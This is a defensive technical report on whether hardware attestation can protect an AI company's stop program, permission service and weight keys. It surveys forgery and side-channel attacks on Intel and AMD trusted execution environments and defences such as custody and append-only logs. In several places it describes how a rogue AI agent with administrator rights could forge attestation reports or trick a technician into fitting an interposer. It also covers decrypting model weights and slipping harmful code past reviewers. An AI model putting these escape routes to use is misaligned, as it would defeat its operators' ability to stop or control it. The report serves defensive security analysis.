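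Seven administrators control the console. Any three can tighten the isolation, but loosening it takes five. An adversary would need to win over five administrators either to loosen the isolation or to block a tightening, because with only four on its side, the other three could still tighten it. Under a simple majority rule, it would need only four for either. However, the actual rule also lets three administrators stop the system without good reason, and as Mickens and colleagues describe it, the same three could order the equipment destroyed.

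The design relies on a separate detector to recognise misbehaviour, which is the hardest part of oversight. The detector is a trusted black box in this design. If it misses something, the isolation levels don't change unless an administrator notices.

Guillotine's effect on speed is also unknown. Its hypervisor would examine every request the model sent to a GPU, and Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that small delays to each request can add up. In one of their tests, a simulated language model sent the GPU about 181 instructions for each step of its output. Confidential mode delayed each instruction slightly, which made the step 2.41 times slower. When the software sent the whole step as one batch, the slowdown was only 4 per cent. Batching might make Guillotine's slowdown acceptable too, but the hypervisor would then have to check a whole step at once.

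## Software and side-channel attacks on attestation

Manufacturers design TEEs to withstand a hostile administrator, but researchers have broken them several times using software alone, most recently in November 2026. These are the attacks that an AI agent with administrator rights is closest to being able to mount, because they don't require physical access to the machine.

### Leaks, corruption and forgery

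Some attacks leak a secret from protected memory without changing the code. The harm depends on which secret leaks. If an attacker learns the key that signs permissions, they can approve any job while the permission service runs as its operator intended.

Other attacks corrupt protected memory, changing code or data after the hardware has measured it, so the attestation report still matches.

An attacker can also forge a report, giving the verifier a valid signature on a false statement. One way is to get genuine hardware to sign the wrong measurement. In this attack the key never leaves the chip, so the attacker can forge reports only through that machine, and only until someone repairs it.

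Stealing the attestation key is worse, because the thief can then pass every check, whatever code the server is running. The thief waits for the nonce and signs it together with *H*(*c\**), the hash of the approved code, which is usually not secret. This can be done on any computer, even one without a TEE. The operator also has to doubt earlier reports signed with that key, because there is no way to tell from them whether the hardware or the thief signed them.

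Many leaks happen through side channels. Modern processors save time by guessing which data a program will need and working ahead. When a guess is wrong or forbidden, the processor discards the result but may leave traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. Another program can sometimes work out the data by timing its own operations.

Power use can also reveal secrets, even to an attacker without measuring equipment, because processors report it to software. AMD describes PowerHooK, an attack that recovers parts of encryption keys from these readings. The company believes PowerHooK exploits already known vulnerabilities.

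### Four cases from 2018 to 2025

Foreshadow, an attack on Intel SGX that Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published in August 2018, let software on the same machine read an enclave's memory through traces left in the cache. The team could read the attestation key from the Intel enclave that held it and then sign false reports. To protect users' privacy, SGX's signing scheme at the time hid which machine had signed a report, so one stolen key cast doubt on reports from many uncompromised machines.

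Intel responded with new attestation keys and new microcode, the updatable code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. An SGX report includes the processor's patch level, so a verifier could refuse machines without the fix.

ÆPIC Leak (2022) required administrator rights but no timing measurements. A fault in some Intel processors let software read leftover data directly, including SGX keys. Intel again issued updates, and the patch level could show which machines had them. But according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable machines kept a "trusted" attestation status for months after the disclosure. A verifier that relied on that status would have accepted both patched and unpatched machines.

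CacheWarp (2023) let a hostile hypervisor undo the most recent memory changes in one of AMD's confidential virtual machines, so that the machine carried on with old data. In a demonstration, this got past a login check. The measurement taken at launch stayed correct throughout. AMD released a microcode update that fixed the flaw on processors that support SEV-SNP, and SEV-SNP reports include the microcode's patch level. Some of the CacheWarp researchers later found another way to corrupt these machines, described in *StackWarp* by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues. AMD has patched that flaw too.

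EntrySign (2025) was a flaw in how AMD processors verify microcode. Google researchers found that the processors would accept microcode AMD had never approved, because the signature check used a hash function that wasn't secure enough for this purpose. An administrator on the host could therefore change how the processor behaved and defeat the protection of a confidential virtual machine. The *security center* of MiTAC Computing, a server maker, lists a microcode update for every affected platform, and new SEV firmware for some of them to support attestation. With both installed, a virtual machine's owner can use the attestation report to confirm that the host has the fix.

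### Fabricked

The 2026 attack Fabricked shows most clearly how an attestation report can falsely indicate that a system is intact without anyone stealing a key. The PSP, a small security processor inside AMD's server processors, is the root of trust for SEV-SNP. When SEV-SNP starts, the PSP fills in the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and it later signs the attestation reports.

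Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, assume an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware but has no physical access to the machine. That firmware configures how data is routed around the chip. By changing the routes, the team diverted the PSP's entries before they reached the table. Start-up finished without an error, but the table no longer kept the hypervisor out of protected memory.

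The team then gave an altered virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. The PSP signed a report that described the harmless version, and the forgery worked every time. On a server running a company's permission service, the same attack could hide the removal of the permission check, because the report would still describe the version that contained it.

In a second test, the report was accurate when the PSP signed it. The team then switched on a debugging mode that lets the hypervisor read and change a virtual machine's memory. A report would normally show that this mode was on, but the virtual machine had already been attested. The switch took 1.59 milliseconds on average over 1,006 trials, and the virtual machine could not detect it.

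The attack requires control of the motherboard firmware, which is hard to get. Schlüter and colleagues used a motherboard that accepts custom firmware, but many manufacturers allow only firmware they have signed. The researchers reply that SEV-SNP is supposed to be safe even if the motherboard's maker is hostile, and that cloud providers often use boards of their own design. The attack therefore still counts against AMD's security claim, but an AI company defending its own servers can benefit from the manufacturer's signature check. The company can also have a separate chip, such as Google's Titan, examine the firmware before the processor starts, which should catch the alteration. The SEV-SNP report alone won't reveal it, because AMD's design doesn't verify the motherboard firmware.

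AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, to a missing check that the settings had been locked. AMD fixed it with new firmware and publishes the minimum patch level for each line of server processors, so a verifier can tell a patched machine from an unpatched one. Schlüter and colleagues identified a second cause. The chip applied routing rules meant for attached devices to the PSP's memory traffic, and they couldn't tell whether correcting this would take new hardware.

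The attack ran on a Zen 5 processor, AMD's newest generation at the time. The team lacked a suitable motherboard to test the previous two generations, but AMD issued fixes for those too.

### BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior

Two related attacks did not rely on the motherboard firmware. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) needed only the hypervisor's privileges. It makes the PSP change settings that the hypervisor is not allowed to change itself. The researchers used it to forge attestation reports and turn on debugging, with complete success on both Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors.

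The fixes for BreakFAST shipped in the same firmware packages as the fix for Fabricked, but they are harder to verify through attestation. AMD (2026) at first listed patch levels for BreakFAST that an attestation report could show, then removed them on 24 September without giving a reason. A machine that reports the minimum level for Fabricked probably has the BreakFAST fixes too, since most operators will have installed the whole package. But AMD doesn't publish that level as a test for BreakFAST, and a verifier protecting a shutdown path shouldn't treat it as one.

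In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) also started from the hypervisor's privileges and made the PSP use out-of-date copies of memory. This let them forge a virtual machine's security records, including its attestation report. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* rates the flaw as medium severity and says that exploiting it requires precise timing. Schlüter and Shinde report that their attack always worked on the two processors they tested. Both may be true, because a hypervisor decides when each virtual machine runs and so has unusual control over timing. AMD released fixes but lists no patch level that an attestation report could use to show they are installed.

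Mior became public in November 2026. Like Fabricked, it requires control of both the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware, along with an attached device such as a graphics card, which an AI server is likely to have. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the ETH Zurich team accessed a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and also made a malicious virtual machine's reports describe a harmless one. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding switched on, an option that stops the hypervisor from reading even encrypted memory.

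The fix for Fabricked doesn't prevent Mior, a separate flaw. AMD lists SEV firmware dated 12 August for Mior, but planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December. A confidential virtual machine's attestation report includes the SEV firmware version, so a verifier should be able to require that part of the fix.

The other attack disclosed that week, Skyfall, leaks data but doesn't forge reports. A team from ETH Zurich and Google used the hypervisor's privileges to recover a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. They made the virtual machine pause at a convenient moment, so the test was easier than a real attack, though they say a hypervisor could carry out the attack without this help. Skyfall exploits gaps in the fixes for a group of flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025.

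The series of AMD cases doesn't show that Intel's equivalent is safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered testing it against Fabricked's kind of attack, but Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented, while AMD has published much of the relevant code. Google's Project Zero examined how Intel TDX handles hostile firmware and found no weakness, though it complained about the lack of documentation. More recently, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel's TDX software had critical flaws. They were among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed that November, some of which had no fix yet.

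### How well patching works

Manufacturers have patched most of these flaws, usually before they became public. Researchers demonstrated the attacks on their own test machines, and the AMD attacks from CacheWarp onwards all require privileges that an outsider would first have to obtain. Mior's discoverers also point out that their attack gives an attacker nothing new against an ordinary virtual machine, which the host can already read and change. An operator who moves a stop program into a confidential virtual machine is therefore no worse off if someone breaks the machine's protections, provided the operator hasn't dropped other safeguards because of its attestation reports.

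Updates can also make old signing keys useless, a feature that AMD's design shares with DICE. As Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, explain, AMD derives the key that signs a report from secrets in the chip and the patch level. In simplified form:

*k*(*v*) = *F*(*s*, *v*)

Here *s* is the chip's secret, *v* is the patch level and *F* is a one-way function. AMD's minimum patch level against Fabricked on its newest server line is 5. A machine at level 4 signs with *k*(4), and someone who stole that key couldn't work out *k*(5) from it. Once the verifier requires level 5, it will reject anything signed with the stolen key.

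This protection depends on *s* staying secret. AMD warns that the more serious of BreakFAST's two flaws could let an attacker run their own code on the PSP, where the firmware derives these keys. AMD doesn't say whether such code could have read *s*. If it could, raising the patch level wouldn't restore trust in that chip, because the attacker could derive the new key too.

The patch level also helps only if the verifier enforces a minimum, and only against flaws that have a minimum level. AMD released fixes for three attacks together in late 2025, but it now lists a minimum level for only one of them.

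| Attack | Reported to AMD | Main server fixes released to server makers | Published | Patch level a verifier can require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | 3 August 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 | Yes |
| BreakFAST | 26 September 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 12 May 2026 | Withdrawn in September 2026 |
| Staleus | September 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | None listed |

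### An adversary that already has the privileges

The need for privileges protects well against an outsider, but it is weak reassurance when the adversary is an insider. A TEE is useful largely because it is meant to withstand a hostile host, and BreakFAST and Staleus need only a hostile host. AMD describes the BreakFAST attacker as a local administrator. On an AI company's own server, whoever has full administrator rights on the host can normally control the hypervisor too.

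In July 2026, AI agents obtained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters, which is roughly the access that BreakFAST and Staleus require. OpenAI hasn't said whether the cluster used confidential virtual machines, and no public account shows an agent using any of these attacks. Fabricked and Mior are less immediate threats because they require altered server firmware, and no known incident has involved an agent altering it.

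As with the Supermicro BMC flaw, the need for high privileges lowers the published severity scores. Sardar and colleagues list Fabricked at 5.9 out of 10 and Staleus at 4.0. Scores also vary with who calculates them and how. Sardar and colleagues list the more serious BreakFAST flaw at 4.2, while AMD gives it 8.5. An operator who first patches everything above 7 would fix BreakFAST promptly if they used AMD's score, but would defer it if they used the score listed by Sardar and colleagues.

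### Between discovery and patch

AMD received the report of Fabricked 115 days before the first fix reached server makers. For BreakFAST, the interval was 61 days. The makers then had to prepare their own updates, and operators had to install them and restart their machines. During that time, a vulnerable server could send a forged report, and no verifier could require the patch level that contained the fix, because it didn't exist yet.

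Keeping the flaws secret until the following spring gave operators several months to update before other attackers could read about them. But it also meant that an operator deciding in January whether to interrupt work for an update didn't know that it prevented forged attestation reports. Outsiders who relied on those reports were in an even worse position. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge the problem that cloud providers must hear of a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the fix, even though the providers may be the attackers. In an AI company, the administrators who maintain the servers, and any AI agents that help them, are in the same position as those providers.

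These dates all count from the day researchers told AMD. An adversary who found the same flaw earlier would have had longer to exploit it, and one who kept it secret would face no deadline. The rate of discovery suggests that more such flaws exist. *RMPocalypse*, published in October 2025, also attacked the table of memory ownership and defeated SEV-SNP on three generations of processors with a single write to memory. In the roughly thirteen months starting with that paper, overlapping teams at ETH Zurich published five ways for a hostile host to break SEV-SNP. These researchers are skilled specialists, but they are a small group, and an agent that can analyse firmware could look in the same places.

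The effects of an attack in that period may outlast the patch. If the attacker only altered the stop program, the operator can update the firmware, restart the server and measure the program again. But some designs release the key to a model's encrypted weights when a report shows that the inference engine checks for permission. With one forged report, an attacker could obtain that key, decrypt the weights and keep a copy that runs without permission. No later update could remove that copy.

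An operator can lower this risk by keeping AI agents, and most staff, from administering the hosts that run the permission and key services. This is much easier than restricting access to a whole research cluster because those services need few machines. The operator could also require two services to approve any release of weights, with each service running on a different maker's processors and under different administrators. A flaw in AMD's security processor would then compromise only one of the two approvals. This would double the number of systems to maintain and patch, which is probably worth it for a key that can't be recalled, but perhaps not for routine permissions that expire within seconds.

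## Physical attacks on attestation

A server's memory sits on modules that plug into its circuit board, so the data a confidential virtual machine keeps in memory travels along wires outside the processor. The processor encrypts the data first, but someone who can reach those wires can still watch or interfere with the encrypted traffic. Since 2024, researchers have used that access to defeat attestation on both Intel's and AMD's server processors, with equipment that cost as little as about $10.

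### What server memory encryption leaves out

Server processors encrypt memory in small blocks. In simplified form, the pattern that reaches the memory module is:

*p* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *d*)

Here *E* is the encryption function, *k* the key, *a* the address and *d* the data. The formula has no input that changes with every write, so the same data at the same address always produces the same pattern. If a program keeps a yes-or-no value at one address, an observer who learns which pattern means "yes" can read the value from then on without the key.

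The formula also does not include when the processor wrote the data. If a new value never reaches the memory, the processor later reads the old pattern, decrypts it correctly and does not detect that it is out of date. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) call the missing guarantee *freshness*. If a permission service lost an update to its record of revoked jobs in this way, it could keep approving a job the operator had stopped.

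Intel's older SGX processors for personal computers didn't have these weaknesses. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the server versions lost the protections against altered and replayed memory when Intel raised the amount of memory SGX could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB. The overhead of these protections grows with memory, because the processor needs something like a version number for every block. With 64-byte blocks, 512 MB needs about 8 million version numbers and 1 TB needs about 17 billion, which is far too many to keep on the chip. If they are stored in ordinary memory, they need protection too, and the processor has to take extra steps to check them each time it uses the data.

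Some server processors offer a partial substitute. Intel (2026) describes two modes of TDX, *logical integrity* (the default) and *cryptographic integrity*. The cryptographic mode adds a short code to each piece of data, computed with a secret key, which reveals most alterations. It doesn't reveal when old data has been put back, because an old value still matches its old code.

### Five attacks compared

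The BadRAM attack, published in December 2024, tampers with a memory module so that two addresses lead to the same data. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) put the cost at about $10 and say the attacker needs access to the module only once. Intel's server processors already checked for such duplicates. AMD lists its third and fourth generations of EPYC server processors as affected in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. It released firmware to address the problem and recommends modules that lock the data BadRAM changes.

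The other attacks use an *interposer*, a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM showed that AMD's new check was not enough. Its developers say their board turns malicious after start-up, "with just a flip of a switch", so a check at start-up does not detect it (The Hacker News, 2025). The board costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven, where some of the developers work. Keysight (2025) reports that on AMD machines the attack made the security processor attest to the integrity of a virtual machine that contained a back door.

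The WireTap attack extracted an SGX attestation key just by observing memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of the attack at less than $1,000 with second-hand electronics.

Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on DDR4, an older generation of server memory. On 22 October 2025, Keysight wrote that neither attack directly affected DDR4's successor, DDR5, or Intel TDX. TEE.fail, which affected both DDR5 and TDX, became public six days later.

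| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Access needed | Products affected | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | One visit to a memory module | AMD SEV-SNP | Defeated it, until AMD's fix |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Limited physical access to the server | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | AMD's hardware vouched for an altered virtual machine |
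| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Intel SGX | Extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical access, and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted Intel keys that can sign a false report for any machine |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | One brief visit, and control of the server's software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Overwrote the launch measurement under TDX |

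The costs cover equipment but not expertise, and the DDRop figure, for example, leaves out research and assembly. Even so, Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of this kind of attack at around $170,000. An operator who dismissed physical attacks a few years ago because only a government laboratory could afford them should reconsider.

### TEE.fail and the stolen keys

Attestation under both SGX and TDX depends on a key held in one Intel-signed enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted that key from servers whose attestation status was "UpToDate", meaning the servers had every security update Intel required. With the key, they could create their own attestation keys and sign false reports.

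Requiring a newer patch level works against many software-only forgeries, but it doesn't help here because the servers already had the newest one. Intel has also indicated that no microcode update can change how existing processors encrypt memory. If Intel issued new keys, an attacker with the same access could presumably extract those too.

The team then used the stolen key against NVIDIA's confidential computing. They presented a genuine attestation report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, while the work ran on a machine with no protection. In the tests, an interface for a language model passed NVIDIA's attestation this way. The weak point was the processor's report, not the GPU's keys. A verifier relies on the processor's report to tie the GPU to a protected virtual machine, so once someone can forge it, a genuine GPU report may come from a different computer than the one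 doing the work. If an operator's monitor is a language model, a passing GPU report is evidence that the monitor is running as approved only if the processor's report is also sound.

Protecting the attestation keys wouldn't be enough either. On AMD's newest server processors at the time, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a standard cryptography program inside a confidential virtual machine. The attack worked even with ciphertext hiding switched on, because that option doesn't hide anything from someone with physical access to the memory module. The key that a permission service uses to sign its approvals could leak the same way.

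### DDRop and the overwritten measurement

DDRop, published in September 2026, is an active attack, which alters a server's memory instead of eavesdropping on it. Its board blocks chosen writes to memory, so the old data stays in place. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, DDRop is the first active attack to work on DDR5 and the first to tamper with protected data on an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier attacks could only read it.

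In the result that matters most for attestation, De Meulemeester and colleagues showed that an attacker can start a virtual machine and replace its launch measurement, the hash of its starting contents, with that of a legitimate machine. The hardware then signs a valid report containing the false measurement, so the altered machine passes as the approved one. An inference engine with its permission check removed could use such a report to obtain the key to a model's weights.

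The team also attacked someone else's virtual machine. They read its private memory and, as in Fabricked, switched on its debugging mode. Each attempt to switch it on had a 50 per cent chance of working. They then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation status showed no change.

Reading the victim's memory and switching on debugging worked only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. Overwriting the launch measurement also worked in the stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, because that mode only prevents tampering between virtual machines with different keys, and the attacker's virtual machine uses the attacker's own key. Operators still have good reason to choose cryptographic integrity because it protects a genuine permission service from a hostile virtual machine on the same host, but it doesn't help the verifier recognise a fake one.

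DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's processors, but the researchers report forged attestation evidence only for TDX.

### Out of scope, according to the makers

Intel and AMD both consider these physical attacks out of scope. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change the company's earlier position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for this reason.

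This is a defensible way to design a chip. Chip makers expect servers to be in data centres whose owners control physical access, and protecting against every tool that someone might attach to a circuit board would be very expensive. The makers have also been open about this limit, at least in their technical documents.

Their other statements are harder to reconcile with it. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, February 2026) describes the goal of Intel's confidential computing as protecting sensitive work "even against compromised hypervisors or malicious insiders". A customer could easily take "insiders" to include the technician who replaces faulty memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, system administrators and contractors with access to the racks among the people who could install their board. They also list tampering during delivery and government-compelled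 access.

AMD has also issued fixes for attacks that need physical access, including BadRAM. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another case, in December 2025, in which AMD said the attack was outside its threat model but released updates anyway as an extra layer of defence. Whether AMD issues a fix may depend on whether firmware can solve the problem. Firmware can add a check for duplicate addresses, but it can't redesign the memory encryption.

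Whether the makers' assumption is reasonable for a shutdown path depends on who is checking whom. It may hold for an AI company checking whether its own agents have altered the stop code, because the company can restrict physical access to its machines. A regulator checking whether the company has altered the code is in a much worse position, because the company controls the building and can spend as long as it likes with each machine. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch among blockchain projects, many of which use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the owner of the hardware. The regulator would need some control over the machines in addition to their attestation reports.

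### An attacker without hands

An AI agent can't fit a circuit board into a server, and none is known to have got a person to do it.

These attacks require only brief physical access, and the rest of the work is done in software. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires the attacker to compromise the core of the operating system. DDRop's board takes minutes to install, and everything after that happens in software. A person who installed the board for an AI agent would not need to return or understand its purpose. Agents have already had administrator rights, which are enough for much of the software work, though DDRop also requires the attacker to control the start-up firmware.

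An agent might persuade or pay an employee to give it those few minutes. But a false work order for a memory replacement seems more likely to succeed, because a technician who gets dozens of routine orders a day has no particular reason to suspect one more.

An attacker might not need to enter the operator's building. A key extracted by TEE.fail can sign reports on any computer, so if a verifier accepts every genuine, fully updated Intel processor, the attacker can use a key from a second-hand server. Guarding the operator's servers doesn't prevent this, so the verifier has to accept only reports signed with keys from the operator's own processors.

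### Custody and tamper evidence

Every attack in the table starts with physical access to a machine, so the most direct defence is to control who has that access. AMD's advice on BadRAM includes following good physical security practice. This is difficult to do well across a whole AI data centre, where contractors come and go, but the operator can put the few servers that run the permission and key services in a separate locked cage.

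Because the attacks are quick, occasional patrols add little protection. A guard who looks into the room once an hour has about a one in twenty chance of catching a three-minute attack made at a random time. Cameras and a lock that records each entry would work better, provided that no AI agent can edit the recordings or issue access cards.

Requiring two technicians for any work inside the cage is also worthwhile, because an agent would have to deceive or recruit both. A forged ticket would deceive two technicians as easily as one, so the rule helps most if one of them confirms the job in person with whoever is supposed to have ordered it.

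Tamper evidence can reveal an attack when custody fails. It includes numbered seals on the case, a switch that records when the case opens, and photographs of the inside for comparison at the next inspection. Someone who knows what the memory slots should look like has a fair chance of finding an interposer, because it is an extra part, but a modified memory module is harder to spot. Seals help only if someone inspects them, and a case switch that reports through the baseboard management controller is only as reliable as that controller's firmware.

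Electronic signs of tampering have become less dependable. Earlier DDR5 interposers, including TEE.fail's, were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which a careful operator might have noticed. The newer DDRop interposer is compact and runs the memory at full speed. An unexplained restart is still a useful warning, because technicians normally switch a server off before touching its memory. If the server is in the shutdown path, the operator should open the case and inspect it after any unexplained restart.

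Custody also has to begin before the server arrives. Seals applied on arrival would not reveal that someone had altered the machine in transit. Buying directly from the maker and inspecting the memory on delivery reduce this risk but don't remove it, because an attacker who extracts a key during the journey leaves nothing for an inspector to find.

### Proof of where a machine is

After TEE.fail, some users of TEEs began asking for evidence of a machine's location as well as its software. Chuang and colleagues describe two approaches. In one, the verifier gets proof that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre. In the stricter one, the verifier accepts reports only from individual processors on an approved list.

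A list of approved processors would defeat the attack with a second-hand server, because the verifier would reject a report traced to an unknown processor even if the signature and measurement were correct. An AI company that owns its hardware can make such a list fairly easily by registering each processor when installing it. It should also register its GPUs and record which server each belongs to, since TEE.fail used a report from a GPU in another computer.

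The evidence for these measures is still thin. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting both, which shows that the measures are practical for some users but not how well they resist an attack. Both also depend on the secure place being secure. If an insider extracts the key of a listed processor, forged reports signed with that key will pass until someone finds out and removes the processor from the list. The list does not stop DDRop, because the false report comes from a listed machine in its proper place.

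### Redesigned memory protection

Only new hardware would remove the underlying weakness. De Meulemeester and Wilke identify two sound solutions. One is stronger cryptography, like that used in older SGX processors. They say Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned this approach. The other is to build the memory into the same package as the processor, leaving no exposed wires to attach anything to. This limits how much memory a machine can have, and the owner can't add more later.

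Chuang and colleagues think that protecting large memories without giving up these guarantees needs more research, and they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. An operator buying servers now should therefore not assume that an update will fix the problem while those servers are in use.

The size limit matters much less for some parts of the shutdown path. A large AI model needs a great deal of memory, but a key that signs permissions can be as short as 32 bytes. The operator can keep such a key in a separate security chip that stores it internally and does the signing, so the key never crosses the wires that these attacks exploit. Security chips also have physical weaknesses, as the attacks on TPMs showed, and an adversary who had altered the permission service could still have the chip sign false approvals. But the adversary could do so only while it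 controlled that server, because it would have no copy of the key to use after the operator shut it out.

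## Establishing what the approved code is

An attestation report from sound hardware gives the operator a hash of the compiled program that the processor runs, but the hash alone does not show what the program does. Reviewers read the *source code*, which programmers write and a build server compiles into that program. The operator therefore needs evidence that links the hash to the reviewed source code and covers every step from the review to the verifier's list of reference values.

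A careful release of a stop program would go through five steps:

1. Reviewers approve one exact version of the source code.
2. A build server compiles it. The build is *reproducible* if anyone who repeats it with the same source and tools gets an identical file.
3. The release team signs the program's hash.
4. The team enters the hash in an *append-only log*, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.
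5. The verifier checks the signature and the log entry, then accepts the hash as a reference value.

The log contains hashes, so a company could publish one for its stop program and still keep the source code private.

### Catching a tampered build

Suppose the company's build server compiles version 12 of the stop program and gets a hash that begins 3f9a. An auditor compiles the same source on a separate machine and also gets 3f9a. Before version 13 is built, an intruder takes over the build server and makes it insert an instruction that causes the stop program to skip certain jobs. Reviewers find nothing wrong with the source code because it is clean, but the server's compiled program has a hash beginning c71e, while the auditor's begins 82d0. Because the hashes differ, the release team does not sign version 13 until someone has compared the two files.

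Comparing hashes from independent builders works only if honest builds always match. Many don't, because compilers often record the time or a folder name in the finished file. Engineers have to remove such differences before a mismatch can be evidence of tampering. The builders also need to get their tools from separate sources, because if both download the same altered compiler, they can get the same wrong hash. Two builders would not be independent if they both relied on a package service like the one AI agents took over at OpenAI.

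### Catching a version shown to one verifier

An insider with the release key could sign an altered version of the code and send its hash only to a regulator's verifier. The signature would be valid, and the regulator wouldn't know that everyone else had received a different hash. If verifiers accept only logged versions, the insider has to put the altered version in the log, where the release team can notice an entry it didn't make.

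Whoever runs the log could still show the regulator a different copy. Many logs guard against this with a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs until a single number, the root, remains. The toy hash from the TPM example can show how this works. It joins two numbers, squares the result and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose the log holds four releases with the hashes 12, 40, 31 and 77.

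| Log shown to | Entries | First pair | Second pair | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 12, 40, 31, 77 | 226 | 698 | 73 |
| The regulator | 12, 40, 31, 85 | 226 | 747 | 733 |

To prove that release 77 is in the log, the log's operator supplies 31 and 226. The verifier combines 31 with 77 to get 698, combines 226 with 698 to get 73, and compares this with the published root. For a log of a million entries, such a proof would need only about 20 hashes. The regulator's copy is also consistent, but its root is 733, so the regulator will discover the deception when it compares roots with anyone else.

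Someone has to make the comparison through a channel that the log's operator doesn't control. Until they do, the log doesn't prevent the regulator from accepting the altered version.

### Practice at Apple and Meta

The best-documented deployments protect users' privacy rather than an off-switch, but they also have to show outsiders which code a company's servers run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the measurements of all their code in an append-only log, and users' devices send data only to servers that attest to running logged software. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, so a harmful version could run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it, although Apple couldn't erase the log entry unnoticed.

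Researchers can check a published image against the log and run a slightly modified version of it on a Mac. They can't rebuild the whole image because Apple publishes only part of the source code. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that the first release covered selected components. Researchers have to analyse the rest as compiled code. This is harder, but NVIDIA's team showed with BMC firmware that it can work well.

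Meta's Private Processing runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside confidential virtual machines. Under the release process in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), the company sends each file's hash to a log maintained by Cloudflare, which adds the hash and returns a signature for WhatsApp to check. This lets Meta update its servers without first updating the app on every phone, but anyone who can get a hash signed can add a reference value.

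Meta's white paper describes this log as a simple one without a Merkle tree. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, had objected that Meta's documents used the term "inclusion proofs" when the app was only checking a signature, which doesn't prove that Cloudflare shows everyone the same log. They also point out that Cloudflare's contractual obligations are to Meta rather than to WhatsApp's users. Cloudflare acts as an outside auditor for a different WhatsApp log, which records users' encryption keys, and verifies that log's proofs.

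Eligible researchers can obtain Meta's compiled programs, but the AI models and their system prompts stay private. Rebuilding the programs is harder still. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), a pre-launch security audit, found a hand-compiled bootloader and no reproducible builds. Meta has since automated its builds and added checks on which source each file came from, but Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* says that full reproducibility "remains challenging". Neither company yet lets outsiders carry out the two-builder check on a complete image.

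If an AI company uses a language model as a monitor, a hash can identify the model's weights, but nobody can review billions of numbers as they would source code, and repeating the training run to reproduce them would be extremely expensive. Approving such a monitor therefore means testing its behaviour, and the hash shows only that the installed model is the one that was tested.

### Keeping the list of reference values clean

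The audits also found that a logged version could be the wrong one to accept. According to Trail of Bits, WhatsApp didn't check which of Meta's logs an entry came from, so it would have accepted software from a test log that nobody monitored. Meta fixed this, but not a low-severity flaw in how it hashed private files. The hash left out the files' names, so someone could rearrange the files without changing it. Meta replied that its code reviews and access controls make this hard to exploit. If a stop program's hash had the same gap, it might still match after someone swapped the live list of target machines with a test list.

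A more ordinary danger is that old versions with known flaws remain approved. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that WhatsApp would accept any software image Cloudflare had ever signed, including one with a known vulnerability. Meta first responded by making approvals expire after 90 days. It now releases the base image weekly. Each approval lasts for weeks, except those for AI models, which last for months.

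Meta can also withdraw a version early. It publishes a list of revoked files every three hours, and each list's signature expires after 24 hours, so someone who blocked new lists could keep a revoked version in use for at most about a day. An operator who released a new version of its stop program every week and never removed old reference values would have 52 acceptable versions after a year, and an insider could reinstall whichever was easiest to defeat.

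### When an insider can approve the code

All these checks assume the approved source code is good. If an AI agent writes a harmful change and the reviewers miss it, both builders will still get the same hash, and everyone will see that hash in the log. An agent that can edit the verifier's list can bypass the reviewers.

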